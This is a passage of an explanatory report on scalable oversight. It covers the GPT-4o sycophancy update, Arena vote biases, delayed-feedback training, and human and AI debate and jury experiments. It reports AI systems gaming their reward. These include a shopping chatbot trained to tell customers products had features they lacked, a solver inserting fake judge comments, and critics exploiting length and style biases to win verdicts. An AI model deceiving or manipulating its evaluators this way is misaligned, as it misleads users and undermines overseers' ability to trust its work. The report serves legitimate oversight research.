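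The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, a test in which it normally looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Those users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had no numbers to support this, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

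The episode is valuable because it involved real users and a commercial product, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and said each of several changes may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs data. A thumbs-up also rates one reply rather than choosing between two. The side-by-side preferences were part of testing, and at the least they did not stop the release.

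The problem was also easy to notice once many people were using the model, and OpenAI could see it within two days. A model that had learned to misstate tax deadlines more convincingly would have been much harder to catch, because its users would have had no reason to complain until later.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

The largest public collection of side-by-side judgments comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which supplied the choices in Wen and colleagues' second reading experiment. According to Contrary Research, a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names and discards any vote cast after that. It uses a variant of the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than 5 million votes.

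Hiding the names removes one influence on voters, but they can still see how long an answer is and how it is laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that created the site, introduced "style control" to separate these features from the rest. It covers the length of an answer and the number of headings, bold passages and list items. The approach adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

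ln(odds that A beats B) = rA − rB + c × (difference in style)

The software estimates c and the models' scores together from all the votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a score gap of 0.41. If A's answers are longer by an amount that typically adds 0.30 to the gap, everything else accounts for the remaining 0.11. We would then expect A to win about 53% of votes at equal length.

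Arena reported that after the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. These models are now obsolete, but the size of the change shows that a ranking based on millions of votes can depend heavily on formatting.

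Style control can't show how much of this was error. As with the legal memos, some of the preference attributed to length may be due to useful content, so the adjusted ranking may underrate models whose answers are longer because they contain more of it.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models along with a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place on such a leaderboard. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. After complaints, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and they released a sample of its contests for people to read. Many of its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version later entered the ranking around 30 places lower.

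The two versions may have differed in more than style, so we can't attribute the whole drop to style. Still, it is hard to believe that the tuned version was that much more knowledgeable. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the controls to emojis and emotional tone because models on the site were becoming more expressive.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into side-by-side comparisons partway through. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena has since added a separate correction term for each bias to the formula for its text ranking and several others.

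Arena has also started to rely less on votes for some purposes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June, uses evidence from the work itself, such as whether users downloaded the resulting files or had to ask again. In October, Arena added an "Alignment Index" that checks for unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims that the work is finished. A voter comparing two polished final reports could easily miss these problems.

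Corrections of this kind fix the ranking but don't change the models. A developer that trains on the raw votes still teaches its model whatever the voters rewarded, unless it corrects its reward in a similar way.

### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people later what they think of the advice. A shopper who has just been told that a television has the right resolution will be pleased, but may feel differently once the television arrives.

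Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a test around this idea in *RLHS*. A chatbot advises a customer who is choosing among three products and has a specific requirement, such as 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. True utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. If the product meets it, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

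A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations. In one condition it chose right after the advice, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. When the chatbot was trained on immediate choices, simulated satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. When the choices came after the outcome, satisfaction and utility rose together.

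Two hundred people then tried chatbots trained in these two ways, with 10 people per chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
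|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate choices | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Choices after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots almost identical ratings before the outcome. A developer who collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer either chatbot, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Among people who used that chatbot, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

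Researchers can't ask real customers to make thousands of bad purchases for training, so Liang and colleagues have a model simulate the outcomes. They argue that the simulation can help even if it is inaccurate. When people judge right after the advice, the chatbot can raise its score by making them too optimistic. If the simulator never sees the conversation, exaggeration can't affect its predictions. Its errors may still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong product, but not to lie about it.

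This is the clearest evidence here that training on comparisons can harm the people who use the resulting chatbot, but a model, rather than people, made the comparisons. The human participants only rated finished chatbots, using set questions with prewritten replies. They did not try the original, untrained chatbot, so the evidence that training made it worse comes from the simulation. The setting also made it easier for delayed feedback to succeed, because each customer had one requirement and the outcome showed whether the product met it.

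Delayed feedback lets people judge when they know more, but it helps only if they eventually find out what they needed to know, and in many tasks they don't. The tax authority may take years to notice a missed deadline, and it may never audit the return at all. Flawed research can mislead its readers without anyone learning of the flaw. Someone who did well after bad advice might also credit the adviser for what was luck.

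### The experiment nobody has run

The controlled evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that when the reward can't distinguish true claims from false ones, training can produce work that people approve more often even though it is no better, or is worse. Wen and colleagues' results with programmers and Liang and colleagues' results with shoppers both support this, but neither study used real people's side-by-side choices as the reward. The one experiment that did, using Arena votes, also withheld the text, and its main training result reversed once Chandna and colleagues repaired the experiment.

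The GPT-4o update and the Arena rankings make it likely that the same thing happens to some extent in commercial systems. But several things changed at once in both cases, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how much of the harm came from people's choices.

A direct test would train a current model on comparisons by lay people who had the relevant documents and a realistic amount of time. Other lay people would then choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, with some pairs from before training and some from after. If they chose the wrong answer more often in the later pairs, training would have made lay comparison itself less reliable. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the experiment would need harder questions than Wen and colleagues used, and enough of them to produce a useful number of wrong answers.

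## Do debate and larger panels correct lay judgment?

Training a model to win approval doesn't reward it for pointing out its own mistakes. Debate gives that job to an opponent, and a panel uses several judges in the hope that some will catch what others miss. Researchers have tested debate with human judges since 2022, and the results depend heavily on what the judges could see.

### Judges who cannot see the story

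The early experiments used QuALITY, the reading passages on which Wen and colleagues later trained their models. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed debates of one or two turns about questions on a passage to people who did not have full access to it. The debates did not make these judges more accurate, according to Carro and colleagues.

Later experiments hid the passage from the judge completely but let the debaters prove what it contained. In the design Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge certified quotations from it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single consultant argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. A judge who always believes the consultant is therefore right half the time, the same as a judge who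 guesses.

Michael and colleagues reported in 2023 that debate beat consultancy in this setting. According to Kenton and colleagues, that held for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues got debate to work with AI debaters they had optimized for persuasiveness. People judging these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% unaided, which is about 70% fewer errors.

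The judges in these experiments could not read the text, but most could presumably have answered the questions if they had. Their situation is more like a tax question on which a debater can quote the relevant rule than a dispute in which the judge could read every document and still not follow the reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 without hiding anything from them, debate gave little benefit over asking the judge the question directly.

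Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) also didn't use a hidden text. They had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and separated judges who held mainstream beliefs from skeptics. Their human judges gained less from debate than those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, though they started out more accurate. People have usually made up their minds about COVID-19, so it is hard to tell whether a judge has followed the debate or just kept an old opinion.

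### Unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only a vague opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the true version, a ban on supersonic passenger flights held back an existing market, while in the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and abandoned the idea as unworkable.

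Participants first picked the statement they believed and rated their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants then chose again. In the consultancy condition, people questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had told to defend one of the statements. In each condition, about half the participants began with the wrong general belief about the topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

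| What people did | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a debate on the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Judged a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Judged a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Judged a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

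The p-values include a correction for the number of tests, which can raise them to 1.0. A value of 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that debate had no effect.

The first row probably overstates the benefit. That group started well below the 50% that guessing gives, so people who guessed again would have improved without learning anything. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

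The last two groups read the same kind of debate before their discussions, and their percentages imply group sizes of 127 and 105. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, the share of right answers rose from about 48% to about 59%. That is a gain of 10 points instead of 16, but a final score of 59% among that many people is hard to attribute to guessing.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. The debate group in the first row finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but chance could easily produce a gap that size between groups this small. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate helps than that it outperforms consultancy.

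The study by Carro and colleagues also leaves open whether people learned anything they could apply to other questions. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question, and Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over. But the 95% confidence interval for the related questions runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance, and the difference between the two groups could be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

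The debates may also have been easier to judge than those a trained model would produce. The researchers required each debater to keep to one general position, so the false side on supersonic policy had to argue as though reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, which an opponent can rebut by citing Concorde. A debater free to choose its own lie would presumably pick one that was easier to defend. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

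Confident judges were right more often. Among people who judged a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but that would mean discarding almost three quarters of all verdicts. It would also work only if debaters had not learned to make people confident in wrong answers.

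### When one side argues in a more persuasive style

Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can win verdicts through style. For each of four detective stories, they made one plain debate and 16 altered versions, 68 debates in all. Debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any. In each altered version, one side used a persuasive style in its arguments and rebuttals, while the other side's speeches stayed the same. The side using the style accused the real culprit in half of the altered versions and an innocent suspect in the other half.

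| Style | What it relies on | Shift toward the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | People stay close to what they heard first | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | People accept flawed reasoning that sounds valid | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | People take technical wording for expertise | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | People take length for quality | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

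Across all four styles, verdicts moved 8.6 points toward the side using the style, whether or not that side was accusing the right person (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). No single style had a significant effect. About 80 people judged each one, too few to determine which styles work or whether some work better than others.

Liu and colleagues tested each altered version of a debate on six AI models and kept it only if it moved at least one model toward the side using the style and moved none away. They rewrote the versions that failed. Because of this selection, ordinary jargon might have less effect on people than these figures suggest. But training would select for style in a similar way, since it reinforces whatever wins verdicts.

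The verbose speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to substance. That explanation doesn't apply to any judges swayed by the fallacies or the empty jargon.

Speaking order also seemed to matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker's suspect about 60% of the time whether that suspect was guilty or innocent. However, the same side always spoke first in a given story, and with only four stories, the suspects accused first may simply have looked guiltier.

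The two figures average to an accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. The cases were difficult because the researchers had picked as the second suspect the innocent person readers of the story most often blamed.

People who noticed a style seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about this only after the verdict, so some people may have found a side's style suspicious because they had already rejected its case. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might therefore help, but nobody has tested that here.

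### How both results can hold

Carro and colleagues measured whether people judge better after a debate than before it, while Liu and colleagues measured whether changing one side's style changes how the debate goes. Debate can improve judgment on average and still be open to manipulation.

Suppose people are right 58% of the time after a plain debate, and a persuasive style moves verdicts 8.6 points toward the side that uses it. People are then right about 67% of the time when the honest side uses the style and 49% when the dishonest side does. If each side is equally likely to use it, the style changes individual verdicts but average accuracy stays at 58%. If the dishonest side uses it in three debates out of four, accuracy falls to about 54%. Carro and colleagues' debaters were copies of one model with the same instructions, so neither had much chance to gain an advantage in style.

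The two experiments also differed in what the sides disagreed about. In many of Carro and colleagues' debates, one side was wrong about a plain fact, which the other could correct. In the detective debates, both sides had to respect the facts of the story and disagreed only about what those facts meant. An opponent can expose an invented fact much more easily than a misleading emphasis.

Expert testimony in a music copyright trial is often more like the detective debates. Two musicologists may agree on which notes the songs share but disagree about whether that is unusual. If isolating the matching notes makes jurors hear more similarity, as Lee and Moshirnia expect, the defense's expert can play older songs that contain the same phrase, which gives jurors something to check by ear. If the expert only offers a rival interpretation, jurors may go by which expert sounds more authoritative,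 much as Liu and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

### Deferring to an adviser that is usually right

Consultancy is an easy condition to beat, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. Real AI systems are right much more often, and their users know it. Recchia and colleagues therefore compared their methods with a harder alternative, in which the model gives the answer it thinks is right. A judge can match the model's accuracy in this condition by always deferring to it.

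In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, now long obsolete, and knew that its answers were mostly but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

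People would have scored 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group's hours of research improved on that score. Experts who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the points would lead a layperson toward the right answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answers. Finding nothing is weak evidence that an answer is right, so some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose 30% of wrong answers and no right ones. Someone who finds no problem should then be 81% confident. Confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from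 75% to 57%. In the experiment it rose, which is why Recchia and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports existing beliefs.

The research was of some use. People moved less toward GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to improve accuracy by overruling the model.

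Deference can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 60%, while a model scores 75% on every kind of question. If the person answers what they know and otherwise copies the model, the pair scores 20% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%. That is higher than either scores alone, although the person never examined an argument. If the model scores 99%, the same strategy beats the model alone by only 0.2 points.

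Recchia and colleagues found signs of this in a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model beat both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and those who sent none did best. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped. But people may have talked longer about harder questions.

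In a smaller experiment that came closer to debate, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could chat with it scored 69%, and those who also read one argument for each answer scored 73%. The arguments may have narrowed the gap, but people still did no better than the model alone.

The same comparison makes Carro and colleagues' result less impressive. Several AI models they considered weaker than the debaters got 85% to 93% of the questions right without a debate. A person who simply believed one of those models would have done far better than people did after a debate, when about 59% were right. But deferring to a model is safe only if it is trying to give the right answer, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can assume that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment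 in which people using an oversight method did better than they would have by simply deferring to a leading model.

### Training against an opponent

In all of these experiments, people judged debaters who were not being trained, whereas the original proposal was to train models by debate. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way in August 2026, with a weaker AI model as the judge. One copy of the trained model solved a mathematics problem, and another criticized the solution. The judge read both and decided whether the solution's final answer was correct. Training rewarded the solver for the judge's approval and penalized the critic for it.

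Without a critic, as the earlier comparison showed, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. One of the solver's tricks was to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or the critic, which appeared in almost every solution by 60% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. That closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% from training on program-checked answers:

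(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The 2-point gain matters less than accuracy no longer falling, because a developer who can't check the answers doesn't know when to stop training.

The method worked only because the researchers limited the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, exploited the judge's preference for length, and won almost every time. Accuracy collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post about the work. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Such a limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

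Kenton and colleagues aren't greatly worried by the critic's behavior, because developers would release only the solver. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. The comparison works only if the judge can tell a real flaw from an invented one. A critic they trained to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, but one they rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly.

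Kenton and colleagues also tried the side-by-side format, which may give the most relevant result for lay comparison. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem, and the one the judge preferred earned the reward. The model learned to fool the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that a correct solution would make an incorrect one easier to spot. The experiment was preliminary, and the researchers say only that the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

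One likely reason is that the judge could not use correctness to decide most pairs. If a model is right 73% of the time and its two attempts are independent, both are right in 53% of pairs and both are wrong in 7%, which leaves 40% where the judge can reward correctness. In the 60% where the attempts are both right or both wrong, the judge must still pick a winner and can only do so by presentation or quality of reasoning. That share is probably higher in practice, because a model tends to get the same problems right each time, so its attempts are not independent. Annotators who compare two answers from the same model presumably face this situation often.

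*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from a similar setup with smaller models. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than it did without a critic. But the judge got worse during training, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

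A solver can improve even under a judge that rejects good work, because training depends on differences in reward. If the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of incorrect ones (invented figures), a correct solution still gets four times as much reward on average. The solver stops learning to be correct only when the two rates are equal. The results came from a single training run of each kind, and Wells and colleagues had spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the comparison prompts. They blame the critic's behavior on the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and speaks last.

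Kenton and colleagues' critic also gained from every rejection, and in their main experiment it spoke last too, but their judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. They used word limits, stronger models and harder problems, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found a similar benefit from a critic without training anything. Accuracy fell when they selected programs purely for the judge's approval, and adding a critic prevented the drop, but they used only 10 coding problems.

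*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing competitive debate with collaboration. Two AI advisers who disagree look for the exact point in dispute, and either may change its answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. Much of the advantage probably comes from disagreements that the advisers settle themselves, leaving the judge less to decide. The method assumes that both advisers are honest, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit it as easily as it could exploit a debate.

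No person judged any of these training runs. Kenton and colleagues think developers would also use debate without human judges, because people can't read task records of millions of words fast enough for training. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit samples of the results. A critic trained against an AI judge would learn that judge's weaknesses, and nobody knows how many of those weaknesses people share. A preference for length seems to be one they do share, given what happened with the legal memos.

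### Adding more judges

Instead of giving one judge more help, a developer can ask several judges and take a vote. If each of 11 judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least 6 are right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With p = 0.6, the terms are 0.221, 0.236, 0.177, 0.089, 0.027 and 0.004, which add up to the 75% in the report's first voting example. Majority voting also amplifies a tendency to be wrong, so with p = 0.4 the majority is right only 25% of the time.

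Carro and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They combined the answers of people who had judged debates on the same question into group votes, without any discussion. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy in the human experiments. The gain from before to after the debates was significant with both methods (p = .028).

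Most of that improvement came from the debates. The percentages imply 72 groups, probably of about three people each. If individuals are right 47% of the time before a debate and 61% after it, as these people roughly were, a majority vote of three independent people would be right 46% of the time before and 66% after. The vote therefore widened a gain that debate had already produced. Weighting votes by confidence raised the share of groups that were right from 62.5% to 65.3%, but that is a difference of only two groups, from 45 to 47.

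Weighting judgments by confidence works when confident people are more often right, as they were after these debates. It would backfire with an adviser like the one in the consultancy condition, who made people more confident but not more accurate.

Talking in small groups after reading a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A coordinator ended each conversation after 3 to 10 minutes, so this is weak evidence about juries, which may deliberate for days. The result does suggest that people who have all read the same arguments may have little new to tell each other.

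Panels of AI judges can fail when their members are too alike. Carro and colleagues gave copies of one model different starting beliefs and had them discuss each debate in panels of three. When only one judge started with the right belief, that judge gave up a correct answer 26% of the time. When only one started with the wrong belief, that judge switched to the correct answer only 18% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, and going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

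Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, and a judge who was alone in being right kept that view more often. The judges on these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed putting debates before juries but warned that a jury helps only if its members' errors are relatively uncorrelated. Shared biases can make a jury worse than a single judge.

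An invented example shows what happens to a panel when debaters steer toward such a bias. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on trick questions, which exploit a bias that everyone shares:

| Share of trick questions | One judge right | Majority of 11 right | Very large panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| 60% | 46% | 42% | 40% |

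In the first row, a larger panel is more accurate, but its accuracy can never exceed 80% because it gets every trick question wrong. The second row shows the same judges after the debaters have learned to exploit the judges' blind spot, and each added judge makes the verdict less accurate. A developer who had measured the panel's accuracy only on ordinary debates would have no warning of this. The panel would also look more trustworthy as it grew, because the size of its majority would stabilize even as its verdict became more likely to be wrong.

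Adding more lay judges to a panel does not remove a blind spot they all share. On a technical question, a judge without that blind spot may have to be an expert.
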